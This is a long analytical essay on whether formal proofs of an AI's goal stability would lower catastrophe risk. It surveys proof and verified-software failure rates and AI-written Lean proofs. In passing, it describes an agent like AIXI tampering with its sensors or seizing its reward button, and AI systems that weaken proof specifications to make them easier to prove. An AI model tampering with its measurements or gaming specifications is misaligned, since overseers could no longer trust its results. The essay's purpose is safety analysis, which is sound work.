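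Yudkowsky replied with his argument about a billion changes and denied that he was seeking perfect safety. Muehlhauser had answered Karnofsky in much the same way the year before. Both accepted that an attempt at Friendly AI could fail despite everyone's best efforts, and both used the necessity claim to explain why the attempt was worthwhile. Their answer depends on that claim. If some unproved designs have a decent chance of working, the institute would also have needed to show how much a fallible proof improves on them.

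The discussion under the post turned to what might save people if a proof failed. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and regular on the site, favoured several layers of protection. Dai doubted that extra layers would catch subtle errors.

Some arithmetic supports Dai. Suppose that after the proof there is still a 10% chance that the AI has a bad goal, and that two further safeguards each miss a bad goal 10% of the time. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that the AI has a bad goal and both miss it is 0.1%. Suppose instead that half of the possible bad goals are obvious and always caught, while each safeguard misses the subtle other half 90% of the time. That chance is then about 4%, and a third safeguard of the same kind lowers it only to about 3.6%.

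The true share of subtle errors might well be higher than half, because the people who checked the proof would already have removed most of the obvious ones. In the greenhouse, an alarm that rings when the average temperature drops would catch a program that had stopped heating altogether, but it would miss one that let the north side freeze and overheated the rest. An engineer who specified the average temperature when they meant the temperature of every bed could easily make the same mistake in the alarm.

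Yudkowsky distinguished the core strategy that designers rely on to make an AI safe from the fallback strategies they include in case they have made a mistake. Alarms were fallbacks, and the earlier figure of 1,000 corruptions over a billion changes helps explain why. An alarm that detects 99% of corruptions would very probably detect the first, and the developers could then abandon the design. If they repaired the damage and carried on, as Yudkowsky feared, the alarm would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of detecting all 1,000.

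If a proof is the core strategy, the alarm might have only one mistake to detect. But every reviewer of the proof would have missed that mistake, and Dai's doubt applies to mistakes of that kind.

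## How often do proofs and verified systems fail?

Dai and Karnofsky both expected safety proofs to fail, but neither had figures on how often proofs of any kind turn out to be wrong. We still don't have a good figure, though there is a fair amount of evidence about where failures occur. A step in the derivation may be invalid, the specification may omit something people care about, or the proof may rely on a false assumption about the physical system, for example that a greenhouse thermometer never sticks.

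### Proofs that people check by hand

In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern collected mathematicians' remarks about errors in published proofs and acknowledged that most of this evidence is anecdotal. Ralph Boas, a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly thought that most new results were true but perhaps half of their proofs were "plain wrong". The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote in 1993 that up to a third of papers in mathematics journals might contain incorrect theorems or proofs, though he said most of his information came from one mathematician. A mathematician friend of Anders Sandberg thought far fewer papers were seriously flawed, and Gwern gives that estimate as 1%.

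None of these people reported a count. They probably meant different things by "error", since Boas may have included gaps that an expert could fill in an afternoon.

*Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai, 2014) estimates a minimum error rate for mathematics and physics papers. Kornai took three errors that experts had at first missed and divided by three million, a generous guess at the number of such papers ever published. This gives at least one error per million papers, and each further known error would raise that minimum. Sixty errors would make it one in 50,000, which might still be far too low.

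Two of the three errors Kornai cites were in physics calculations. In one, a group calculated a number needed to predict the electron's magnetism and reported an uncertainty of 0.0035. The corrected value differed by 0.186, more than 50 times the reported uncertainty. That uncertainty covered the imprecision of the calculation but not the chance that the group had set part of it up wrongly.

Kornai wanted safety arguments for AI to contain no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. An error rate per paper isn't directly comparable with one per operation, but no plausible conversion would make up the difference. He concluded that people should rely only on short arguments, like the proof of the first Sylow theorem, a basic result in group theory. He contrasted this with the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up about 20,000 pages by about 100 people. He imagined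 offering people $100 to press a button that would kill them if the result were wrong. He expected few to accept for the classification, but thought most people who knew the proof of Sylow's theorem would readily accept for that theorem.

A wrong proof does less damage if the theorem is true anyway, as it usually is in mathematics. Gwern quotes a story by Gian-Carlo Rota about the collected papers of David Hilbert, which had so many errors that the publishers hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. After three years she had repaired every paper but one without any major change to the theorems. But sometimes the theorem is false. Josip Plemelj published a solution to one of Hilbert's famous problems in 1908 and still believed it when he died in 1967. Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample in 1989.

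Mathematicians seem to have a good sense of which statements are true before they can prove them, but that sense may not carry over to new subjects. Lamport and his colleague Martín Abadi rewrote the proofs in one of their papers in a strict step-by-step format and found serious mistakes in almost all of them, though the theorems were correct. In their next project, they repeatedly sketched convincing proofs of statements that turned out to be false. Sandberg suspected that a person's sense of what is true works only in the field where they acquired it. Nobody had worked on goal stability for long, so safety theorems would probably be false more often than theorems in ordinary mathematics.

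### Three kinds of failure in cryptography

The cryptography examples Muehlhauser cited in MIRI's 2013 post include a failure of each kind. Rabin's 1979 encryption system had a valid proof but an inadequate specification.

The system uses a public number *n*, the product of two large secret primes. To encrypt a message, written as a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*. The recipient knows the primes and can use them to work out the square roots. In a toy version with *n* = 77 = 7 × 11, the message 10 becomes 23, because 100 − 77 = 23. Four numbers below 77 leave a remainder of 23 when squared: 10, 32, 45 and 67.

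Rabin proved that anyone who can find such roots can also find the secret primes. Suppose a machine can find the roots. We choose 10, square it, and give the machine the remainder, 23. The roots 10, 32, 45 and 67 all leave this remainder, so the machine can't determine which one we started with, and half the time it will return 32 or 45. If it returns 45, we subtract 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and there is a fast method for finding shared factors. If it returns 10 or 67, we try again with another number. Breaking the encryption is therefore at least as hard as factoring *n*.

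The cryptographer Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker might trick the user into doing the machine's job by decrypting a number of the attacker's choice. An attacker who sends 23 and learns that the user decrypted it as 45 can find the primes by the same subtraction. Rabin's proof therefore also shows how to break his system. The proof covered attackers who see encrypted messages but can't get anyone to decrypt messages for them, and real attackers sometimes can.

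In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher found a similar gap in an early version of the widely used RSA encryption. An attacker could break it by sending altered messages and studying the error messages that came back.

Other attacks exploit the physical machine. A computer uses power and gives off electromagnetic radiation as it decrypts a message, and statistical analysis of either one can sometimes break the system. Security proofs usually treat decryption as a function that takes in one number and returns another. They assume that nothing else leaves the computer, which is false of any real computer.

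The third kind of failure, an error in the derivation, occurred in a proof for a signature scheme called OMS. Boldyreva and colleagues published the scheme in 2007 and claimed that it was more efficient and more secure than comparable schemes. In 2009 Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break. This time one of the theorems was itself false, and nobody had noticed the error in its proof, although the proof was only four pages long and any reviewer could have read it carefully.

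Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes reviewed more such cases in 2010. A collection of failures doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the schemes with sound proofs and those whose faulty proofs nobody has noticed. But it does show that a program checking formal versions of these proofs would have rejected the one for OMS and accepted Rabin's.

### Bugs in verified software

Verified software lets us see what goes wrong after a computer has checked the proof. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. According to Tolmach and Klaus (2026) in *The proof is in the spec*, its proof establishes that about 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what the specification requires for every input.

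Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who published the proof in 2009, wrote that they had assumed the compiler, which translates the C code into machine instructions, was correct, along with some hand-written assembly code, the start-up code, the cache management, and the hardware. If the compiler mistranslates a line, the theorem about the C code is still true, but the kernel may not work. In 2013 members of the team dealt with this by proving that the compiled kernel matched the C code, though they still had to assume that the processor worked as described.

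Compilers do make such mistakes. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced a program that did the wrong thing.

One of these compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the most notable results in formal verification. Yang and colleagues found errors in CompCert, but outside the part that the proof covered. Some were in the front end, which reads the C program and was then unverified. Others arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction,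 so CompCert could generate instructions that the processor doesn't have. About six years of processor time spent testing the version under development in early 2011 found no wrongly compiled programs.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent with one another even when some of them fail. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

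| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Interface between the verified code and the operating system or network | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Some of these bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The interface code often relied on assumptions that don't always hold on real computers, such as that a log file will be complete after a crash. The researchers found no bugs in the rules the computers use to coordinate, though these rules are a common source of bugs in ordinary distributed systems.

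We can't calculate a failure rate for verified software from 16 bugs in three prototypes, and the researchers may have missed others. But 14 of the 16 were in parts that proof checkers don't check. The other two were in the tools, which is a different problem because a faulty tool may approve a program that it hasn't properly checked.

### AI-written proofs of famous theorems

Until recently, few people used machine-checked proofs because writing them was so laborious. Kornai reported that 15 people, many of them part-time, had needed six years to formalise a single 255-page proof. He noted that nobody had yet formalised Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that the company's AI model Claude had done it in 11 days, mostly without human help. The proof has 13 million lines in the language Lean and includes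 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Language models often make mistakes, but these matter little when the models write proofs. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, verified proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

The largest test of this came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude, has 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

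They began with the specification. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. KIberblick points out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) that Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded the statement to suit his proof. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.

The rest of the work was checking the derivation. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, so they relied on no extra assumptions. Several proof checkers, written by different programmers in different programming languages, accepted the proof, one in less than half an hour.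 They ran on an exported copy, so any malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

Formal proofs show that two of the checkers can never accept a false theorem, given the axioms of set theory. Yudkowsky had said roughly this in 2005, that the remaining doubt would be about the axioms. People who accept the axioms have very little reason to doubt a derivation of 17 million lines.

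Repeating the check also guards against flipped bits in memory. Gwern quotes an estimate by the mathematician Thomas Hales that a 77-hour calculation using 64 gigabytes of memory would suffer about 40 random memory errors. Mathematicians ran that calculation about five times and got identical results.

Kornai's advice to rely only on short arguments is therefore out of date as a way to avoid derivation errors. He also liked short proofs because many people can judge them, and the 2026 proofs are hard to judge this way. Two days after Alpöge's release, KIberblick reported that nobody had yet understood the proof. People can still be confident that the hypothesis is true without understanding why, as long as they understand what it states.

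### What one software theorem covers

Software rarely has a specification as short and familiar as the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use, for example to read a type of file. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler.

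OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed random inputs to a library to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the number of tests and the conditions.

Each theorem covers one of these test programs, compiled for a RISC-V processor. It establishes that, in a formal model of the processor and the Linux operating system, the program will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. OpenNET reports that the work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing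 had missed, including one in the libexpat library that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a library's output is correct. A library for decoding pictures would satisfy the theorem even if it turned every picture into a black square. The theorem also doesn't cover parts of the library that the test never uses, or the versions for the other kinds of processor found in most phones and laptops. It also depends on the model of RISC-V and Linux being accurate. The result is still impressive, because memory errors are a major source of security holes, but someone who heard only that Claude had "verified 123 libraries" would probably imagine a much broader guarantee.

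In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) attempted a more ambitious specification, using AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which roughly means that someone who steals a key today can't use it to read earlier messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and the other agents had to prove the approved version.

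The part that people have to trust is thus about 0.4% of the size of the proofs, but it is still 26,000 lines long. Gwern quotes the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who cited crude estimates of one to ten errors per thousand lines in professionally written programs. At that rate, 26,000 lines would contain between 26 and 260 errors. The real number may be much lower, because many mistakes in a specification make it impossible to prove, so people notice them. Mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove are the most likely to survive.

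### Wrong specifications from AI

Errors are common when an AI writes both the specification and the proof. Tolmach and Klaus summarise several recent studies of this. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in emphasising that proof alone isn't enough, but the figures come from other researchers.

In one study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. 89.5% of the translations compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If both percentages refer to the same set of attempts, about a third of the translations that compiled had the wrong meaning.

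Cornish and colleagues (2026) gave AI translators deliberately false statements, such as "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. One translator restricted *x* to whole numbers. No whole-number power of 3 equals 5, and in logic an impossible condition implies anything, so the false claim became a theorem that Lean would accept. In the same way, one could prove that a greenhouse program keeps every bed warm whenever the outside temperature is both above 30 and below 10 degrees. Cornish and colleagues found such silent changes in all the specially trained translators they tested, and the translators that handled true statements best made the most.

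An AI can also misdescribe the program it is supposed to verify. In another test, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the software Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. A description of another system, ZooKeeper, kept old votes that the real program would have overwritten. Descriptions by leading AI models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

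A valid proof about such a description applies to some other program. An AI that verified its own machine code, as the projects on Signal and the 123 libraries verified theirs, would avoid this mistake if its description of the processor was accurate. It would still need a correct statement of what its goal means.

Having another AI review the specifications helps only partly. In a study of specifications for programs in the Rust language, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. As a rough estimate combining figures from different studies, if a third of the specifications are wrong and the judges catch three-quarters of those without rejecting any good ones, about 11% of the specifications that pass are still wrong. These mistakes were made by AI models working without expert review, so they don't show how often specialists get a specification wrong, but the three specification bugs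 that Fonseca and colleagues found show that specialists sometimes do.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend using fixed rules, not a language model, to translate code into its formal description. They also suggest running the description and the real program on the same inputs to see whether they behave alike. Another precaution is to settle the statement to be proved before anyone looks for a proof, because an AI rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement.

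Machine checking has nearly eliminated derivation errors wherever people use it carefully. The PowerPC error and the attacks that measure power use show that false assumptions about hardware occur, but not how often. Specification errors may become more common, because AI has made proofs much easier to produce while a person still needs time to work out whether a theorem means what it should. Mathematicians had been studying the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years when Alpöge released his proof, and nobody needed to ask whether it was the right statement to prove. A formal statement that an AI's goal has stayed the same would be new, and far fewer people would have examined it.

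## Does the hedged view escape the objection?

Suppose somebody writes down a formal statement of an AI's goal, proves that every rewrite will preserve it, and has a computer check the proof. The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to the Large Hadron Collider also gives the risk of switching this AI on. Let *X* be a catastrophe, and let *A* mean that the whole safety case is sound. The case includes the derivation, but also the choice of goal, the formal statement of it and the description of the machine. Then

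P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*) P(¬*A*).

The most generous assumption is that a sound case makes catastrophe impossible, so that P(*X*|*A*) is zero. The institute didn't go that far, since an AI can pursue a good goal and still fail. But if we grant it, what remains is

P(*X*) = P(*X*|¬*A*) P(¬*A*).

Ord and colleagues note that safety reports quite often conclude that a catastrophe is completely impossible. But a report can show this only on the assumption that everything it relies on is true. The risk is zero only if the argument can't contain a flaw or if no flaw could do any harm, and nobody can promise either about an AI. The argument-flaw objection therefore rules out any claim that a proof makes an AI certain to be safe.

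The hedged view claims only that a proof would lower the risk, not that it would remove it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unproved AI has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe and that the safety case for a proved one has a 30% chance of being flawed. If a sound case rules out catastrophe and a flawed one leaves the risk at 90%, the overall risk with the proof is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. The possibility of a flaw keeps the risk above zero, but it is still much lower than it would be without the proof.

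To show that a proof with a 30% chance of being flawed hadn't lowered the risk at all, a critic would have to argue that a flawed proof makes catastrophe at least 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely as having no proof. That is impossible if an unproved AI is 90% likely to cause a catastrophe, because no probability exceeds 100%. It is possible if an unproved AI carries only a 20% risk, since an AI with a flawed proof would then have to cause a catastrophe at least two-thirds of the time. So the hedged view is easiest to defend for people who are very pessimistic about unproved AIs, as the institute was.

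### Why a flaw matters more than it did for the collider

Critics of Ord and colleagues could answer that a collider which nobody has proved safe will still almost certainly not destroy the Earth.

The institute couldn't use this answer, because it held that an AI without sound safeguards would almost certainly be disastrous. Yudkowsky wrote at the end of his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the great majority of provably stable goals that look plausible at first glance "will also kill you". If so, P(*X*|¬*A*) is near 1, and the remaining risk is roughly P(¬*A*), the chance that the safety case has a flaw.

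This makes a big difference even when the two safety cases are equally reliable. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the figure Ord and colleagues granted the collider for the sake of argument, and the world population is 6.5 billion. If a flawed collider case meant a one in a million chance of disaster, flaws would add less than one expected death. With the AI, they would add about 650,000. To keep expected deaths under 1,000, the limit Ord and colleagues used as an example, the AI's designers would need a safety case with less than about a 1 in 6.5 million chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues thought the chance was above 1 in 1,000 for many scientific arguments.

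P(¬*A*) is an upper bound on the risk, because an AI whose proof had an invalid step might keep its goals anyway. A wrong goal is less likely to turn out harmless, at least in the institute's view, since almost all wrong goals are deadly.

The same pessimism also makes a proof more valuable. Before anyone writes a safety report, the chance of a collider disaster is perhaps one in a million, so the report can't remove more risk than that. If an AI built without a proof is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, a safety case with a 10% chance of a flaw removes about 90 percentage points of risk. Physicists can also avoid the risk by leaving the collider off and losing some data, but the institute expected other people to build a dangerous AI if it did not build a safe one.

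### What Karnofsky's 90% implies

Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even after 100 experts had checked the argument. If a sound argument makes disaster impossible, all of that risk has to come from the chance that the argument is flawed. That chance must then be above 90%, even if a flawed argument always leads to disaster. If one flawed argument in twenty would turn out well by luck, it must be above about 95%. Karnofsky was thus committed to saying that an argument that had passed the best review anyone could arrange was at least nine times as likely to be flawed as sound.

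Karnofsky's estimate is far more pessimistic than any of the mathematicians' guesses about published proofs, including Boas's guess that half of them were wrong. But those guesses were mostly about derivations, and Karnofsky was worried about much more. Someone could reach his figure by giving the formula, the values behind it and the AI's model of the world each a 46% chance of being right, independently of one another, since the chance that all three were right would then be about 10%.

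He can also be read more narrowly. The argument that his 100 reviewers check is about the AI's utility function, and *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* lists a flawed model of the world as a separate danger, which could cause a catastrophe even when the utility function is safe. On this reading, P(*X*|*A*) isn't zero. If it were 50%, a total risk of 90% would require only an 80% chance that the argument about the utility function was flawed.

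Yudkowsky's answer to the 90% figure depended on what Karnofsky meant by it. He suspected that Karnofsky might be imagining programmers who put all their work into a carefully checked proof that turns out to be about as relevant as a proof that the processor does arithmetic correctly. In that case he thought 90% was too low. He wrote that safety depends mostly on "proving the right thing". If Karnofsky was allowing for a great effort to choose the right theorem, and for a design that could detect some of its makers' mistakes, Yudkowsky asked how he could be so sure that the effort would fail. He argued that the human brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, so the number of things to get wrong is limited.

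A reader asked how anyone knew that the problem was finite, and pointed out that hackers had recently broken into Chrome by chaining 14 separate bugs. Even if the problem is finite, the chance of success depends heavily on how reliably the designers avoid each mistake. Suppose there are 100 ways to get the goal wrong, any of them fatal, and the designers avoid each with 98% reliability. Their chance of avoiding all 100 is about 13%, which is close to Karnofsky's estimate. With 99.9% reliability it is about 90%. The disagreement is about how reliably people can find such mistakes before they have seen a powerful AI run.

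Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky's objection is weaker than it looks. He wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong. Karnofsky's point was that there would be a penalty, because humanity might not get another chance after a wrong guess. But Karnofsky gave no evidence for his specific figure of 90%, and 50% or 70% would have supported most of what he concluded about the institute.

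### Multiplying the chances

A simple product shows which errors limit the value of a proof. All the numbers in it are illustrations, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose the designers have a 0.5 chance of choosing the right goal and stating it correctly. If they manage that, they have a 0.8 chance of describing the machine correctly, and if they manage both, a 0.9 chance of producing a derivation without mistakes. The chance that everything is right is

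0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Near-perfect checking raises the last factor to almost 1, but the total only to 0.40. Raising the chance of a right goal from 0.5 to 0.6 instead, without improving the checking, would bring the total to 0.43.

In 2012 there was good reason to think that the chance of giving an AI the right goal was low. The researcher Marcus Hutter had described an ideal agent, AIXI, in exact equations. Roughly, AIXI predicts what its sensors will report after each possible plan and chooses the plan whose predictions score best. In a comment under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that designers could give AIXI any goal about its sensor data but no goal about the world outside. In a greenhouse, for example, they could ask it to keep the thermometer readings between 18 and 24 degrees, but not to keep the beds themselves in that range. An agent able to tamper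 with the thermometers could easily comply by changing the readings.

Yudkowsky wanted to start with a much simpler case, the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which small patterns called gliders move around. He asked for an agent that would try to make gliders however it came to represent its universe. Nobody knew how to specify such an agent, even with unlimited computing power. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter had accepted, after talking to the institute's staff, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its own reward button.

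AIXI also shows how the description of the machine can be wrong. Its equations treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on. Yudkowsky remarked that such an agent might drop an anvil on its own head, because its model doesn't include the possibility of breaking itself. One could prove valid theorems about this agent that wouldn't apply to a real computer that its own actions could destroy.

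So far the product makes proof look like a minor part of the problem. It leaves out the chance that the goals survive every rewrite, which is where the institute expected proof to matter. Without a proof, and with a fixed chance of corruption at each of a billion changes, survival can be practically impossible. The invented figures then look like this:

| | No proof | Proof, ordinary checking | Proof, near-perfect checking |
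|---|---|---|---|
| Right goal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right description of the machine | not needed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct derivation | not needed | 0.9 | about 1 |
| Goals survive every rewrite | near 0 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Chance of success | near 0 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

An AI without a proof doesn't depend on a formal description of its chip or on a derivation, so its column leaves out those factors. On these figures, having a proof adds 36 percentage points, and perfecting the checking adds another four.

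The table favours proof because of the entry "near 0". If we assume that every flaw in the proof is fatal, the proved AI has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of getting through its rewrites. To match that over a billion changes, an unproved AI would need a risk of about one in three billion per change, which seems out of reach. Over twenty changes, it would need a risk of about 1.6% per change, which a careful team might well achieve.

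### A lower risk, a low risk and a reason to launch

Someone who says a proof would "work" may mean that it would lower the risk, that the risk would then be low, or that people should then switch the AI on. The objection affects each of these claims differently.

The objection does not refute the claim of a lower risk. In the table, the chance of catastrophe falls from nearly 100% to 64%, even though the safety case is more likely to be flawed than sound. Karnofsky also allowed for a limited reduction in risk.

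The objection does undermine the claim that the risk is low. A 64% chance of catastrophe is appalling by any ordinary standard, and on the institute's own assumptions the risk stays about as large as the chance of a flaw. Only independent evidence that flaws are rare could make it small, and the proof can't provide that evidence. Yudkowsky didn't call the risk low. He wrote that with a proof of stable self-modification the AI "might work", whereas with no proofs at all "doom is guaranteed". This was sixteen months before Muehlhauser published his slogan, which evidently paraphrases it. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser marked Yudkowsky's post as an authorised response from the institute.

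Whether to switch the AI on depends on the alternatives as well as the risk. Suppose launching now has a 36% chance of success, and waiting ten years to build a better safety case would raise that to 60%. If nobody else will launch an AI in the meantime, the designers should wait. If there is a 40% chance that somebody launches an unproved AI first, and that AI is certain to be disastrous, waiting succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6, the same 36%. If the chance of being beaten to launch is higher than 40%, launching immediately is the better gamble.

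The institute had reason to think the true figure was high. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* argued that a team willing to use a mixture of imperfect safety techniques would be well ahead of one that first had to perfect a theory. But estimating the figure means judging rivals, laws and timing, and a theorem about the AI's code has no bearing on those. Karnofsky's scenario combines the questions, because in it the institute finishes its argument and then activates the AI, but someone could fully accept the hedged view and still refuse to activate it.

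### Could a fallible proof do harm?

The calculations above assume that a flawed proof is at worst useless. If having a proof makes people behave differently, the total risk can rise even though the AI itself is safer.

One danger is unearned assurance, meaning confidence that a proof inspires but doesn't justify. Suppose that an unproved AI is certain to cause a catastrophe if launched, but most developers are too frightened to launch one, so the chance that anyone does is only 30%. The total risk is 30%. Now suppose a proof lowers the risk of catastrophe from a launch to 64%, but reassures developers so much that someone is certain to launch. The total risk rises to 64%, even though a launch is safer than before. The proof would have reduced the total risk only if the chance of a launch had stayed below about 47%.

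Dai later made a general version of this argument. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025), he distinguishes safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand from obscure or commonly overlooked ones. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see that a problem is unsolved. Solving the visible problems therefore brings deployment forward while the hidden ones remain, and Dai concludes that such work may have little or even negative value. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) describe a similar effect, in which AI that seems safe attracts more funding, and the extra funding may bring a dangerous system sooner.

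A goal-stability proof is likely to run into this kind of trouble. Anyone can understand that a computer has checked a proof and found no errors, but far fewer people could judge whether it is the right theorem to prove about the goal, which is where most of the remaining risk lies. The institute's history is also discouraging, since newcomers heard "provably Friendly" and missed the conditions.

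The best reply is that assurance is dangerous only when it exceeds the evidence. Developers who publish a 64% estimate of P(¬*A*) next to the theorem are unlikely to reassure anybody. One commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, who mostly agreed with Dai, wasn't very worried that progress on visible problems would make people overconfident. The danger also shrinks if competition would push developers to launch regardless of what they knew. If they are certain to launch with or without a proof, the proof can't cause the launch, and it lowers the total risk from nearly 100% to 64%. I'd still count unearned assurance as the most serious threat to the hedged view, because caveats usually get lost as a claim spreads, even when the mathematics is correct.

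#### One wrong assumption in every proof

All of an AI's proofs may rest on the same wrong axiom or the same bad statement of the goal. Further theorems would then add no assurance, and every successor would inherit the mistake.

The institute wanted this sharing because it replaces a billion separate risks with a single one. Copying one design across different AIs is also better if a single bad AI is enough to ruin the world, but variety is better if good AIs can restrain a bad one. Suppose ten groups each build an AI, and each design has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw. If they all copy one verified design, there is a 10% chance that all ten AIs are bad and a 90% chance that none are. If they work independently, the chance that at least one is bad rises to 65%, but the chance that all ten are bad falls to one in ten billion. The institute expected the first very powerful AI to be unstoppable,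 which favours a single design that people have checked as thoroughly as possible.

Researchers can at least make the checking more independent. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, deriving the same result from different models, and setting up a "red" team to argue that the risk is real. For an AI's goal, that could mean two groups writing the formal statement separately and a third trying to construct an AI that satisfies it and does something terrible. This would probably catch some assumptions that only one group makes, but it wouldn't help with those that all the groups share.

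#### Effort that could go elsewhere

Even if a proof lowers the risk, the people who worked on it might have lowered the risk more by doing something else. Karnofsky thought building AI as a tool was one such alternative. Improving the choice of goal is another, since raising that factor from 0.5 to 0.6 increased the product more than perfecting the checking did.

The defence depends on how small the factor for accumulated corruption is. When one factor in a product is almost zero, improving the others achieves almost nothing. If an AI is bound to lose its original goal, raising the chance from 0.5 to 1 that this goal was right doesn't help. Proof therefore deserves priority if accumulated corruption is that bad, but otherwise has to be weighed against other work. Yudkowsky also denied that the choice was so stark, since he would have wanted nearly the same team to build a safe tool.

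AI can now write long derivations in days, so most of the effort that a proof takes away from other safety work goes into deciding what to prove, which Yudkowsky considered the main task anyway.

#### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne also argue that partial safety can make an eventual failure worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her grip. Giving it to her only ensures that she falls from higher up, so it is kinder to refuse.

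Their argument about AI has the same form. They say AI will certainly fail seriously at some point, meaning that it will directly cause at least 10,000 deaths. The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse the result, and safety measures postpone the first failure until the AI is more powerful. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, so they shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to aircraft maintenance checklists, for example, because those don't obviously make aircraft more dangerous in future.

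Goal-stability proofs fit the pattern closely, because they are meant to let an AI keep rewriting itself and become more powerful. Suppose an AI without a proof is sure to fail early, and an AI with one has a 64% chance of failing late. The proof reduces the expected damage only if a late failure is less than about 1.6 times as bad as an early one. If the early failure would kill 10,000 people and the late one would kill everybody, the proof greatly increases the expected number of deaths, and it is worth having only if people set a very high value on the 36% chance of success.

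One way the proof's defenders can answer is to reject the premise that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues support this premise by pointing out that fallible people write the safety code, set the rules and build the off-switches, and that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. These are good reasons to expect eventual failure when every safeguard has to work again and again. They don't apply in the same way to a goal that somebody has to state correctly only once. The chance of getting it right may be only 36%, but anyone who succeeds doesn't face that kind of failure later.

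They can also question whether failing early would limit the damage from an unproved AI. The climber stops climbing when she falls, but an AI that has lost its original goal has no reason to stop improving itself, so it might lose the goal while weak and do its damage when strong. In that case early and late failures are about equally bad, and a 64% chance of failure is better than a 100% chance. The climber argument is stronger for errors that stop the program, like the bad rules that crashed in Eurisko. So it matters whether unproved self-modification tends to break an AI or only to change its goal, and nobody has much evidence about that for very capable systems.

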